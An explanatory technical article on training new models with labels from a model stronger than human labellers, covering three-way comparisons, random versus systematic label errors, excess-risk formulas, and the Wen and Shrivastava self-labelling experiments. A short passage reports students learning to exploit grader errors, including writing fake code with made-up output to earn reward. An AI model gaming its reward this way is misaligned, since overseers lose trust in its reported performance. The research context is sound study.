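# Training new AI models on labels from a model stronger than human labellers: accuracy, calibration and inherited errors

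## What changes when a stronger model replaces human labellers

Machine-learning models learn many tasks from examples that people have labelled. A radiologist outlines the tumour in a scan, or a paid worker picks the better of two chatbot replies, and a training program adjusts a new model until its outputs match these labels. People did this work because nothing else could do it well. On a growing number of tasks, however, an existing model now gives the right answer more often than the people a developer could hire, so the developer can use it to label the training data for the next model.

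A stronger model can replace human labellers to save money or to improve accuracy. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès and Ilyas, 2025) notes that expert labels are expensive, and that models can now predict protein structures or grade other language models' replies at a fraction of the price. It nevertheless calls direct substitution untenable where label quality is critical, as in medical diagnosis, and proposes mixing expert labels with predicted ones. If people mislabel 40% of the items and a model mislabels 20%, the model's labels may be better for training, depending on which items it mislabels and what else the new model learns from its labels.

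The supervisor is the source of the training signal, here either people or a model. The student is the new model that learns from that signal. Ground truth is the correct answer, determined independently of both the human and the model labels, such as a biopsy result for the scan. A superhuman supervisor is a model whose labels on a given task are closer to the ground truth than those of the people who would otherwise do the labelling.

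A model can be very capable in general and still label a particular dataset badly. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for sorting photographs of data-centre hardware, trained the same classifier on about 7,800 images, once with human labels and once with a model's labels. The classifier reached 68.9% accuracy with the human labels, 6.2 points higher than with the model's. The comparison is imperfect because the test answers also came from human annotators, who had seen model suggestions. *Taurus* (2026) used a language model to help annotate CT scans, and student models trained on the system's basic labels also did much worse than those trained on human labels. In one of its datasets, 13 of the 78 training labels had the wrong orientation, which none of the system's editing commands could fix.

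### Answers, preferences and probabilities

The simplest training signal is an answer, such as "this image shows a cat" or "this proof is wrong". In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each question from OpenAI's GPT-4o and used the majority answer as the label. They then fine-tuned Llama models, Meta's openly available language models, on these labels. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. A written demonstration, such as a full solution to a problem, also counts as an answer.

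A supervisor can instead say which of two responses is better, or give each response a score. A preference carries little information because it ranks the two responses without showing what a good one would look like. Developers therefore usually train a reward model, which scores outputs, on many such preferences. They then use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour in the student earns high scores. Scores can be more detailed than preferences. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several leading models grade each response against a list of criteria, and the median grade on each criterion is used to train a smaller grading model. Taking the median reduces the noise from any one grader but doesn't correct a mistake that most of the graders share.

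The richest signal is a full probability distribution, or soft label, such as a 70% chance that a digit is a 4 and a 30% chance that it is a 9. For a language model, the distribution covers tokens, the word fragments that make up its text. In *RM-OPD* (2026), the student model writes its own judgment of two responses and learns, at every token, from the probabilities that a specialist teacher model assigns. The teachers had learned from ordinary preference labels, so one training pipeline can contain more than one form of supervision.

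People can supply soft labels too, if enough of them label the same item. If seven out of ten annotators read an image as a 4, the label gives 4 a probability of 70%. But that figure measures disagreement between people, while a single model computes its 70% from the image, so the two may not mean the same thing. A fair test also has to use the same form of label for both, because comparing single human answers with a model's full probabilities changes both the labeller and the form of the label.

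### The three-way comparison

To measure the effect of replacing human labellers with a stronger model, an experimenter trains three copies of the same student model on the same items with the same recipe. The first copy gets human labels, the second gets the stronger model's labels, and the third gets the ground truth. The experimenter then tests all three on the same unseen items and scores them against the ground truth, which gives accuracies H, M and T respectively. M − H is the effect of switching supervisors, and T − M is the accuracy lost to the stronger model's remaining errors.

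Both differences are necessary, because without H we can't tell whether the switch helped, and without T we can't tell whether a student stuck at 77% was limited by bad labels or by its own ability. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) calls the result of training on ground truth the strong ceiling, which is roughly the best the student can do at the task when the labels don't limit it.

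Wen and colleagues came close to running all three arms. The task was to pick the man's post from a pair of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman. The bloggers had reported their own gender, so the correct answers didn't depend on either set of labellers. Five recruited people got 60% right on a sample of test pairs. The student reached 80.5% with the true labels and 77.0% with GPT-4o's, so GPT-4o's errors lowered its accuracy by 3.5 points. The human arm is weaker evidence because it used only 48 labelled examples, 53.8% of them correct, which the researchers placed in the student's prompt. That student was less accurate than the one with true labels, but either the incorrect labels or the small number of examples could explain the gap.

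The experimenter also has to decide how to measure success. *HumanDec* (2026) trained image models on correct labels and on the choices people had made, in 36 combinations of model, data split and random seed. Training on correct labels gave higher accuracy in 22 combinations and training on human choices did so in two, with the rest too close to call. But models trained on human choices were better at predicting what people would choose in 32 combinations, and clearly worse in none. A model of human perception should therefore be trained on human choices rather than correct labels.

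When the aim is to measure accuracy against the truth, the test labels have to be independent of every supervisor in the comparison, because a student will naturally score well against its own supervisor's labels. *Training Lightweight Gaze Models without Target Gaze Annotation* (2026), a study of models that predict where people are looking, measured this effect. Two students had errors of 0.174 and 0.172 against their own supervisors' labels, which made them look better than a student trained on human annotation, whose error was 0.210. Against the human annotation, the two students' errors rose to 0.303 and 0.325.

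Reference labels drafted by a model are still not independent of it after a person checks them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) measured how well GPT-4 assigned topic labels to quotations, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and spurious labels. On one topic, the same GPT-4 labels scored 0.28 against labels from people working alone and 0.82 against labels from people who could see GPT's suggestions.

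The problem is worse when the items are ambiguous. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) includes digit images on which people disagree. Under the original, synthetic answer key, students trained on synthetic labels were about 28% more accurate on those images than students trained on human labels. Under a new human key, their accuracy fell by 23 to 32%. An image that could be a 4 or a 9 has no independently correct label, so the ranking of the students depends on which key is used.

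### Four ways to be stronger than people

"Stronger than the human labellers" usually means more accurate on average. It could also mean more accurate on every item, or more accurate than a panel of people who pool their answers, or than people with proper tools and enough time. These claims differ greatly in strength, and often there is evidence only for higher average accuracy.

*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) makes part of this precise for questions with numerical answers. An answer's error is its squared distance from the truth, and E is the average over questions. M is the model's error, Hᵢ is the error of person i, and P is the error of the panel's averaged answer.

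| Sense of "superhuman" | Condition | The model does at least as well as |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | E[M] ≤ average over i of E[Hᵢ] | a typical person |
| Medium | E[M] ≤ E[P] | the panel's averaged answer |
| Strong | E[M] ≤ smallest E[Hᵢ] | the best single person |
| Super-strong | E[M] ≤ E[smallest Hᵢ] | whoever is best on each question |

The medium sense implies the weak one, because the error of an averaged answer is never larger than the average of the individual errors. The other senses are not so neatly ordered. Suppose the truth is 100 and two people answer 90 and 110, so their average is exactly right. A model that answers 105 is more accurate than either person but less accurate than their average. Because all four conditions are averages, even a model that meets the super-strong one may do worse than people on particular questions.

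An invented example with right-or-wrong labels shows what this means for training data. People and a model each label the same 1,000 items:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Humans right | 520 | 80 |
| Humans wrong | 280 | 120 |

The humans label 600 items correctly, or 60%, and the model 800, or 80%, so the model is clearly superhuman in the first sense. A developer who switches from the humans to the model gains 280 correct labels and loses 80, for a net gain of 200. That is a good trade on most tasks, but the student now gets wrong labels on 80 items that the humans labelled correctly. Those items make up 40% of the model's errors. They may do little harm if they are scattered, but if they are all, say, scans of children, the student may learn to misread children's scans, and the developer could not detect this from the 80% figure. Someone who could always tell which supervisor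 to believe would have 880 correct labels, but no one can tell that from the labels alone.

The model's 80% accuracy also doesn't show how it compares with a panel of labellers. Suppose the items are yes-or-no questions and each labeller has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. A majority vote of 25 labellers is then right about 85% of the time, which beats the "superhuman" model. But real labellers tend to get the same items wrong, and if they all fail on the same 40% of items, a panel of any size stays at 60%. Individual scores are therefore not enough to predict a panel's accuracy, which has to be measured directly.

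Human accuracy also depends on time and tools, such as whether a paid worker has half a minute per item or an hour and a reference library. If the hour let people correct 250 of their 400 errors in the invented example, they would reach 85% and overtake the model. Cunningham gives the example of content moderation, where the official right answer may be a majority vote of paid raters or the considered judgment of a senior employee. A model could agree with the true reading of the rules more often than the raters' vote does, but less often than the senior employee does. Finding out which human labels a given model is more accurate than is a research problem in itself, especially when nobody can look up the answers.

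### What the practice is not

Mechanically, learning from a stronger model's labels is often just distillation, which means training a student to reproduce another model's outputs or probabilities. Engineers mostly distil to get a cheaper model, so they judge success by how close the small model comes to the large one, without considering how well human labels would have done. The GPT-4o arm in the blog experiment is also distillation, but it is relevant here because the experiment compares it with human labels and true labels.

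Burns and colleagues studied what looks like the reverse situation by fine-tuning GPT-4 on labels from a model of about GPT-2's ability. This setup stood in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The researchers looked for weak-to-strong generalization, in which a student outperforms the weaker supervisor that labelled its data. The two situations can overlap, because a model that labels data for a larger successor may be stronger than the people it replaces but weaker than its student.

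A model can also label its own training data. In the main method of Wen and colleagues, a program searches for a set of labels in which the pretrained model can predict each label from all the others, subject to simple rules such as that two different answers to the same sum cannot both be right. The student trained on these labels scored 79.7% on the blog task, higher than when it was trained on GPT-4o's labels. But this method adds no outside information, whereas a separate supervisor can provide something the student lacks. When the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model marked that preference as the one they wanted.

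The last related method uses a program to check the reward, for instance by comparing a final answer with a known solution. If the solution is right, the student learns from ground truth and no labeller's judgment is involved. The reward is only as accurate as the answer key, though. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* trains its grading model with this kind of automatic check, but the key consists of the median grades from the leading models, so the grading model still learns from model labels even though the check is exact.

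### Where developers already use model labels

Developers have used training signals from models for years, at first in narrow areas. In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, described a training method in which a model used a written set of principles to choose the more harmless of two outputs. These choices replaced human feedback in reinforcement learning, and the model being trained received no human data on harmlessness.

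The practice has since spread to other kinds of training data. In January 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude produces conversations, model responses and rankings of possible responses that can be used to train future versions of Claude. The announcement gives no figures on how those rankings compare with human ones. Anthropic has also described research that trains a model on whole documents written by language models, which is a large-scale form of supervision by demonstration.

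People still help train new models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) lists synthetic data from other models among the training material and describes crowd workers who select preferred responses and test the models for safety. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025) lists human-preference data among the material used in the later stages of training.

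Wen and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, did run a direct comparison at close to production scale. They trained one reward model on labels that the pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet had produced for itself and another on Anthropic's production-grade human labels, then used each to train an assistant. The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding, where the researchers suspect the human labels were of higher quality. The comparison included only two of the three arms, and it had no ground truth because the scores came from another reward model.

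## Random and systematic label errors, and why they affect accuracy differently

A student's accuracy depends on the kind of errors in its labels as well as their number. Suppose a hospital wants a model that sorts scans into healthy and diseased. One group of labellers is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to what the scan shows. Another supervisor is right 90% of the time but mislabels every scan from one older machine, which produced the other 10%. With enough labels, a student trained by the first group can become almost perfect, while a student trained by the second supervisor stays at 90% if it can recognise the older machine's scans, because it learns to mislabel them too.

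A good student predicts the most common label among similar inputs. In any large group of similar scans, labellers who are right 60% of the time give more right labels than wrong ones, and the majority of 101 such labels is right about 98% of the time. The rival supervisor mislabels every scan from the older machine, so a student trained on more of its labels still learns the wrong answer for those scans.

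The human labellers' mistakes are random errors, which vary unpredictably between similar items and so average out over many labels. A student model can learn the labelling model's mistakes because they are systematic, meaning that they follow from features of the input. Accuracy is calculated from both kinds of error together.

### When random errors cancel

*Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) proves that, with two classes, if every label has the same chance ρ of being wrong and ρ is below one half, the best rule for predicting the noisy labels is also the best rule for predicting the true ones. A student's excess error, the gap between its error rate and that of the best rule, is at most 1/(1 − 2ρ) times as large on the true labels as on the noisy ones. For labellers who are wrong 40% of the time, that factor is 5, so the student needs far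 more data, but the noise puts no fixed limit on its accuracy.

Not every student can take advantage of this. Cannings and colleagues ran a simulation in which nine items in ten belonged to one class, and flipped 30% of the labels. Two flexible methods remained fairly accurate and approached the lowest achievable error rate, 7.0%, as the amount of data grew. Linear discriminant analysis did not, because it summarises each class by its average and its share of the data, and after the flipping about 79% of the items labelled as the rare class really belonged to the common one.

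Training can tolerate even more random error when there are more classes. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that certain neural networks still approach the best possible accuracy as the training set grows if the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes, almost 90% of the labels can be wrong, provided the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other nine classes. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained a network to over 90% accuracy on handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled one, though training with such noisy labels needed a larger dataset.

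Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, showed that label errors do no lasting harm to accuracy even when the chance of error varies between inputs, as long as that chance stays below one half and doesn't also depend on the true class. A student can therefore still learn the right answer for scans that labellers misread 45% of the time, but it will learn the wrong one for scans they misread 55% of the time.

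Errors that fall mostly on one class can reduce accuracy at lower rates than errors spread evenly across classes. Suppose 60% of the patients whose scans look a certain way have the disease, and the labellers miss 30% of diseased cases but never label a healthy patient "diseased". Only 42% of these scans then get the label "diseased", so the student classifies them all as healthy, although most of the patients have the disease.

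Developers rarely know which labels are wrong. Im and Grigas (2023) proved in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* that without this knowledge, no method that uses only the noisy labels can guarantee an error rate below a fixed multiple of the average share of wrong labels. To guarantee a lower error rate, developers need some true labels or strong assumptions about the data.

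Burns and colleagues compared systematic and random errors by training students on two sets of labels of equal accuracy. One set came from a classifier that used only some of the student's own input features, so the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly. For the other set, the researchers flipped true labels at random until the accuracy matched. Students trained on the first set were barely more accurate than their labels, while those trained on the second were substantially more accurate. The researchers also tried writing the weak supervisor's answer into every question, so the student could easily copy it. The student then closed about 0.2% of the accuracy gap between its supervisor and a strong model trained on true labels, compared with about 20% on the original tasks.

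### An exact formula for a simple student

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, calculated the size of both effects for a student simple enough to analyse exactly. The student predicts a number, such as a credit score, as a weighted sum of its inputs. It chooses the weights by least squares, which means it minimises the total squared distance between its predictions and the labels. The formula uses these quantities:

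- n is the number of labelled training items.
- d is the number of inputs, and so the number of weights the student has to learn.
- B is the supervisor's squared systematic error, averaged over items.
- τ² is the variance of the supervisor's random error.
- The excess risk is the average squared distance, on new items, between the student's prediction and that of the true weights.

For n greater than d + 1, the result is:

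excess risk = B + τ²d / (n − d − 1)

The first term comes from the error in the supervisor's weights. Suppose the true weights are β, but the supervisor labels items using β + δ, plus some noise. Least squares fits the student to these labels, so the student's weights centre on β + δ. Every new label contains the same error from δ, so more data can't remove it, and it adds B to the student's risk.

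The second term comes from the noise, which scatters the student's weights around that centre. If the inputs are uncorrelated and on the same scale, each weight has a variance of about τ²/n, so the d weights together add about τ²d/n. The exact divisor is n − d − 1 because the training inputs are a random sample, and an unlucky sample gives poor estimates of some weights. The two terms add because the noise averages to zero, so it neither cancels nor reinforces the systematic error.

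Sudjianto and Burakov compare a model's labels with recorded outcomes, which have random noise of variance σ² but no systematic error. A student trained on outcomes has an excess risk of σ²d / (n − d − 1). If the model's labels are less noisy than the outcomes, they give the better student only below a crossover sample size:

crossover n = d + 1 + d(σ² − τ²) / B

The paper doesn't apply the formula to human labellers, but human labels also have a systematic and a random part, so we can substitute them for the outcomes. The following illustration uses five inputs and invented numbers. The model's labels have a squared systematic error of 0.05 and a noise variance of 0.2. The human labels have a squared systematic error of either zero or 0.30 and a noise variance of 1.3. The table gives the student's excess risk.

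| Training items | Humans, no systematic error | Model | Humans, systematic error 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.464 | 0.121 | 0.764 |
| 50 | 0.148 | 0.073 | 0.448 |
| 116 | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.359 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.051 | 0.307 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.050 | 0.301 |

If the human labellers have no systematic error, training on the model's labels gives a better student below 116 items and a worse one above, even though the model is clearly the better labeller, with an average squared error of 0.25 per label against the humans' 1.3. If the humans' squared systematic error is 0.30, the model's labels give a better student at every sample size, because the model's systematic and random errors are both smaller.

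The two groups of people average 1.3 and 1.6 in error per label, so a developer who looked only at those figures would have trouble telling them apart. Yet switching to the model is a mistake in one case and clearly right in the other, at least with a large dataset. The crossover is also sensitive to small differences in systematic error. When the humans and the model both have systematic error, the B in the crossover formula becomes the model's B minus the humans' B. If the humans' B were 0.04 instead of zero, the crossover would move from 116 items to 556.

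### Mixing two sources of labels

A developer with both kinds of label for every item can train on a weighted average of the two. Let λ be the weight on the model's label and 1 − λ the weight on the human one, and write C for d / (n − d − 1). If the people have no systematic error and the two supervisors' random errors are independent, the weight that gives the lowest excess risk is:

λ = Cσ² / (B + C(σ² + τ²))

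This equals the excess risk of the student trained on human labels alone, divided by the sum of the two students' excess risks, so the source that would give the better student gets more weight. In the illustration, the model's best weight is 67% with 50 items, 50% with 116, 11% with 1,000 and about 1% with 10,000. It falls because C shrinks as n grows. More data averages out the noise in both sources, which was the human labels' only fault, but leaves the model's systematic error.

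Mixing the two sources' labels helps most near the crossover, where each source alone has the same excess risk. With 116 items, the half-and-half mixture has an excess risk of 0.030, half that of either source alone, although the developer has to pay for two labels per item. The gain is smaller if people and the model tend to make errors on the same items. Sudjianto and Burakov used an example in which the two sources' errors were positively correlated. With 27 items, the best mixture put 42% of the weight on the model and had an excess risk of 0.20, compared with 0.31 for outcomes alone and 0.40 for the model alone.

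If the people also have systematic errors, the weight on the model stays above zero. If the squared systematic errors are 0.30 for the people and 0.05 for the model, and are unrelated, the best weight on the model settles at 86%. This leaves a squared systematic error of 0.043, slightly less than the model's own, so the human labels still help despite their larger systematic error. If both err in the same direction, the human labels are useless in the long run.

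### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes Gaussian inputs, which follow a bell curve. When Sudjianto and Burakov simulated inputs with more frequent extreme values, the risk of a student trained on outcomes was 35% higher than the formula predicts with 12 items and 7% higher with 95. This assumption therefore matters mainly for small samples.

The assumption of a linear student matters more, because it obscures how the split between random and systematic error depends on what the student can represent. A language model at its most predictable settings always gives the same item the same label, so none of its errors are random in the everyday sense. They still act as noise for a student that can't learn the pattern behind them, but a more capable student may learn that pattern and reproduce the errors. When Sudjianto and Burakov gave the student only three of the five inputs in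 one example, the squared systematic error it inherited fell from 0.238 to 0.075, and the rest of the supervisor's distortion became noise in the labels.

B therefore depends on both the supervisor and the student. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, constructed two cases in which the supervisors' average squared error is 5, but the student's risk is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. The cases differ only in whether the student can represent the largest errors. They also proved that no amount of unlabelled data is enough, in general, to identify which of several supervisors will give a particular student the lowest risk.

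Sudjianto and Burakov also tested the direction of their result on real text, using nonlinear students and non-Gaussian inputs. The task was to predict whether a complaint about a credit card would end in a payment to the customer. A simple statistical model trained on complaints from 2015 to 2018 served as the supervisor, and each student learned from 64,000 later complaints. The researchers assigned penalties for missed cases and needless reviews. The total penalty per 1,000 complaints was 90.0 for the supervisor, 89.6 for the student trained on its probabilities and 82.7 for the student trained on actual outcomes. This is consistent with a sample size beyond the crossover, but the researchers trained each student only once and at one sample size, so they couldn't locate the crossover.

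The formula also assumes that the training items are fixed. In reinforcement learning, the student writes the answers that the supervisor grades, so it can learn to write answers that the supervisor wrongly rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic grading, notes that a student can learn to trigger or avoid a systematic error but not a random one.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained language models to add and subtract decimals. They used a grader that knew the right answers, then added errors of their choice to its grades. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. Rejecting correct answers written in a particular format had a similar effect, because the models learned to avoid that format.

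Wrongly accepting bad answers did lasting harm. When the grader accepted any answer close to the right one, nearly every wrong answer was earning a reward by about the 50th training step, and learning stalled. When it accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off too early. When it accepted any response containing "python", accuracy fell almost to zero because the student started writing fake code with made-up output. The grader's initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes, and accuracy could collapse even when the grader wrongly accepted very few answers at the start.

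### How systematic are human label errors?

Whether human labels eventually become more accurate than a model's depends on how much of the human error is systematic. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides human error into three parts: difficulty that all annotators share on some items, differences in reliability between annotators, and slips that an annotator makes on one occasion but not another. Slips average out. An annotator's personal bias also averages out if many people share the work, but it is systematic if one person labels everything. Errors caused by shared difficulty remain however many people the developer hires.

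The study applied this method to 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, then reviewed the labels two months later. The odds of a wrong label varied most between items, with a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's log-odds scale, compared with 0.30 between annotators and 0.22 between occasions. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a wrong label, while surface features such as sentence length predicted almost none of the errors. However, the reference answer was the annotators' consensus, so the study couldn't detect errors that they all shared.

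Image labels can be checked against an independent answer. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) had three paid workers label each of 50,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object. Single labels were wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote halved this to 9%. If the workers had erred independently, about 44% of the images would have had at least one wrong label. Only 40% did, so the errors were somewhat concentrated on the same images. On about 240 images, all three workers gave the same wrong answer, which would almost never happen by chance. A statistical test also confirmed that the errors depended on what the image looked like as well as its true class.

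These patterns made the labels harder to learn from. Wei and colleagues compared the human labels with artificial ones that had the same rate of confusion between each pair of classes, but whose errors didn't depend on the individual image. A standard network was 4 to 6 percentage points less accurate when trained on the human labels, although the gap was only 1.2 points on a related task with 100 classes.

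One training method recovered much of the lost accuracy by setting suspect labels aside and learning from those images without them. It reached about 95.2% accuracy with single human labels and 95.4% with true ones. On the task with 100 classes, where 40% of the human labels were wrong, it reached 71.1% with human labels and 76.9% with true ones. *Human-annotated label noise and their impact on ConvNets* (2023), a study of aerial and satellite images with 32 labellers, also found that errors cluster on certain categories and images, and that these clustered errors harm students more than evenly spread ones do.

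The strongest evidence of shared human error comes from a language study, *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (Chong, Hong and Manning, 2022). It used tweets in which both experts and a crowd had labelled each word's part of speech. Even after a majority vote, the crowd disagreed with the experts on 20.46% of the words. The researchers then replaced growing shares of the expert labels with wrong ones. Random errors did little harm to the student's true accuracy, but human errors steadily reduced it. When the test labels contained the same human errors, the student's accuracy appeared to rise.

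A larger crowd helps only up to a point. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, give the expected squared error of an average of k labels as:

μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

Here μ is the labellers' average bias, V is the variance of one labeller's error around that bias, and γ is the correlation between two labellers' errors. Only the last term shrinks as more labellers are added. Amin and colleagues asked people and language models to estimate what share of a group would find a comment toxic. Averaging more people's estimates reduced the error quickly at first, but the gains then levelled off. Averaging repeated answers from one model helped only modestly, because its answers varied little and most of its error was bias.

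## Experiments comparing human, model and true labels

The formula in the previous section predicts the effect of switching supervisors only if the developer knows how much of each supervisor's error is systematic. An experimenter can measure the effect without knowing this by training the same student on different labels. The closest existing test is the blog experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which people and models had to pick the post written by a man.

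### The human labels in the blog experiment

Wen and colleagues hired five native speakers with long experience of reading and writing through the freelancing site Upwork. They labelled 100 test pairs and 48 training pairs, with five labels for each pair. Their labels were correct 60% of the time on the test pairs and 53.8% of the time on the training pairs. No whole number out of 48 comes to 53.8%, so the training figure is presumably an average over the 240 individual labels, not the score of a majority vote.

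If the 60% is also an average, a majority vote of the five people would be right about 68% of the time with independent errors, and less often if several of them got the same posts wrong. With 100 test pairs, the 60% could be off by up to ten points. Even so, the student trained on GPT-4o's labels, which scores 77%, is clearly better at this task than the typical person in the group, and probably better than their majority vote.

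It is much less clear that the human labels were worse for training. The student saw only 48 of them, in its prompt, and labels that are right 53.8% of the time are hard to distinguish from random ones. In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues reran parts of the experiment and found that examples with random labels made the model considerably less accurate on this task than no examples. We would therefore expect about the same poor result from 48 nearly random labels from any source. Several thousand human labels might have done much better, because a student can average out the random part of human error.

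In the rerun, Shrivastava and colleagues also measured a higher baseline for the Llama model with no labels, about 75% accuracy compared with Wen and colleagues' 65%. Shrivastava and colleagues suspect that a stray space at the end of the original prompt explains part of the difference, because it leads Llama to predict a number next. With true labels in the prompt, they measured about 78%, slightly below the original figure. GPT-4o's labels improved the student's accuracy by 12 points or 2, depending on which baseline is right. With either baseline, the student was more accurate than the people before it saw any labels.

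### GPT-4o's labels on mathematics and misconceptions

Wen and colleagues compared true labels with GPT-4o's labels on two other tasks that have an answer key. In GSM8K, the student judges whether a proposed solution to a school mathematics problem is correct. In TruthfulQA, it judges whether a proposed answer is true, for questions that people often get wrong because of a popular misconception. Each task had 2,560 training items. The student was the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama for GSM8K and the 70-billion-parameter version for the other tasks.

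| Task | True labels | GPT-4o's labels | Student's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's gender | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |
| GSM8K | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |

GPT-4o's errors lowered the student's score by 3.0 points on GSM8K and 10.1 on TruthfulQA. Repeated runs varied by less than two points, so at least the TruthfulQA drop is far too large to be chance. TruthfulQA questions target false beliefs common in human writing, which GPT-4o learned from, so its errors there may be unusually systematic.

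The GSM8K answer key depends partly on a model. A solution counted as correct only if it had valid intermediate steps and the right final answer, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked the steps against a reference solution. This probably matters little for the comparison, since Claude didn't supply the labels in either arm. It matters more that neither task had an arm with human labels.

In all three rows the student did better with its own labels than with GPT-4o's. That is surprising because GPT-4o is generally more capable and, as Wen and colleagues point out, also had the advantage of extensive training on human feedback.

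### How a model labels its own data

The self-labelling method, Internal Coherence Maximization, starts from a pretrained model and a set of items with no labels. It looks for the labels that give the highest score on this formula:

score = α × Σ log P(label of item i | item i and all the other labelled items) − number of contradictions

Wen and colleagues call the sum mutual predictability. The program computes each term by hiding one label, showing the model the remaining items with their labels, and recording the probability the model gives to the hidden label. The sum is high when all the labels seem to follow a single rule that the model can recognise. But the sum alone would reward labelling everything "true", which makes every label easy to predict. The second part of the score prevents this by subtracting a penalty for each pair of labels that cannot both be correct. The constant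 α sets the balance between the two parts and is normally 50.

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the program searches step by step:

1. It picks a few items, typically eight, gives them random labels and repairs any contradictions.
2. It draws another item, with a strong preference for items that share a rule with one already labelled. It can also draw an item that already has a label, which lets it correct earlier mistakes.
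3. It shows the model all the other labelled items and gives the new item the label that the model finds most probable.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the permitted combinations for that pair and keeps the one with the highest score.
5. It keeps the change if the total score goes up. If the score goes down by an amount Δ, it keeps the change with probability exp(−Δ/T).

The temperature T starts at 10 and falls slowly, as 10/(1 + 0.99 log n) at step n. A change that lowers the sum of log-probabilities by 0.1 reduces the score by 5 points. The program keeps such a change about 61% of the time at the first step, but only about 1% at step 2,560. Accepting some bad changes early stops the search from getting stuck on a poor set of labels. The researchers then train the student on the final labels as if they were external labels.

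A small example in the paper uses four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of that. There are 16 ways to mark them true or false. The consistency rule requires exactly one statement in each pair to be true, which leaves four. Two of those mix the concepts, such as by favouring both honesty and cheating, so each label is a poor guide to the others. Of the other two, one consistently favours good conduct and the other bad conduct. The model assigns a higher probability to the one favouring good conduct, given what it learned about the word "harmless" from its training text.

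The self-labelling arm measures how much of the benefit of true labels a student can get without a supervisor, so it is a useful reference point for the GPT-4o arm. It doesn't test a superhuman supervisor, because self-labelling adds no outside information.

The self-labelling figure for TruthfulQA is probably too high. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the consistency rule required two answers to the same question to get the same label if they had the same label in the answer key, and different labels otherwise. For example, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all proposed answers to a question about the biggest European city that isn't a seat of national government. A model that knows London is wrong can use the rule to infer the correct labels for the other three. GPT-4o labelled each item separately, without this help. Wen and colleagues found that removing the rule made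 the results on TruthfulQA only moderately worse, so the rule may not explain the whole nine-point lead over GPT-4o's labels. It doesn't affect the gap between GPT-4o's labels and the true ones.

The algorithm has also been hard to reproduce. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code on the gender task with the original settings, label accuracy rose to about 65% and then fell to about 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems, but one of Wen's co-authors had replicated the main findings with separate code and a different model. Shrivastava and colleagues also got good results from a much simpler procedure. The model labels items in rounds, and its answers from each round become examples in the next round's prompt. With contradictions removed between rounds, this procedure was as accurate on the gender task as prompting with true labels. So the finding that a student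 can do nearly as well with its own labels, at least on small datasets, doesn't depend on the original algorithm.

### Eliciting a skill and teaching one

To explain why a model's own guesses would be nearly as useful as true labels, Shrivastava and colleagues tested an extreme case in which the examples in the prompt had random labels, which contain no information about the right answers. Across GSM8K, TruthfulQA and Alpaca (a set of human preference judgments), these examples closed between 53% and 93% of the accuracy gap between a prompt with no examples and one filled with correctly labelled examples. On GSM8K, accuracy levelled off at about 61% with random labels but reached about 68% with true labels.

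Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something other than correct answers. A pretrained Llama model was trained on a great deal of solved arithmetic and can often tell a good solution from a bad one, but a bare prompt doesn't reliably get it to do so. A few examples show it the type of question and the form the answer should take. Because these examples elicit a skill the student already has, a few labels are enough, and errors in them do limited harm provided that the labels still indicate the right task.

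Teaching a skill means giving the student information it lacks, which depends much more on correct labels. Shrivastava and colleagues saw this when they increased the training sets for GSM8K and Alpaca from about 2,000 items to about 30,000. Accuracy with true labels rose by about ten points. With the simple self-labelling methods it mostly didn't rise, and in some runs it collapsed to 50–55%, close to guessing. Fixing the labels in advance prevented the collapse, but the extra data still didn't help. They didn't test Internal Coherence Maximization at the larger size, partly because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of items. Labelling 256 items with the larger Llama model took hours on four high-end chips.

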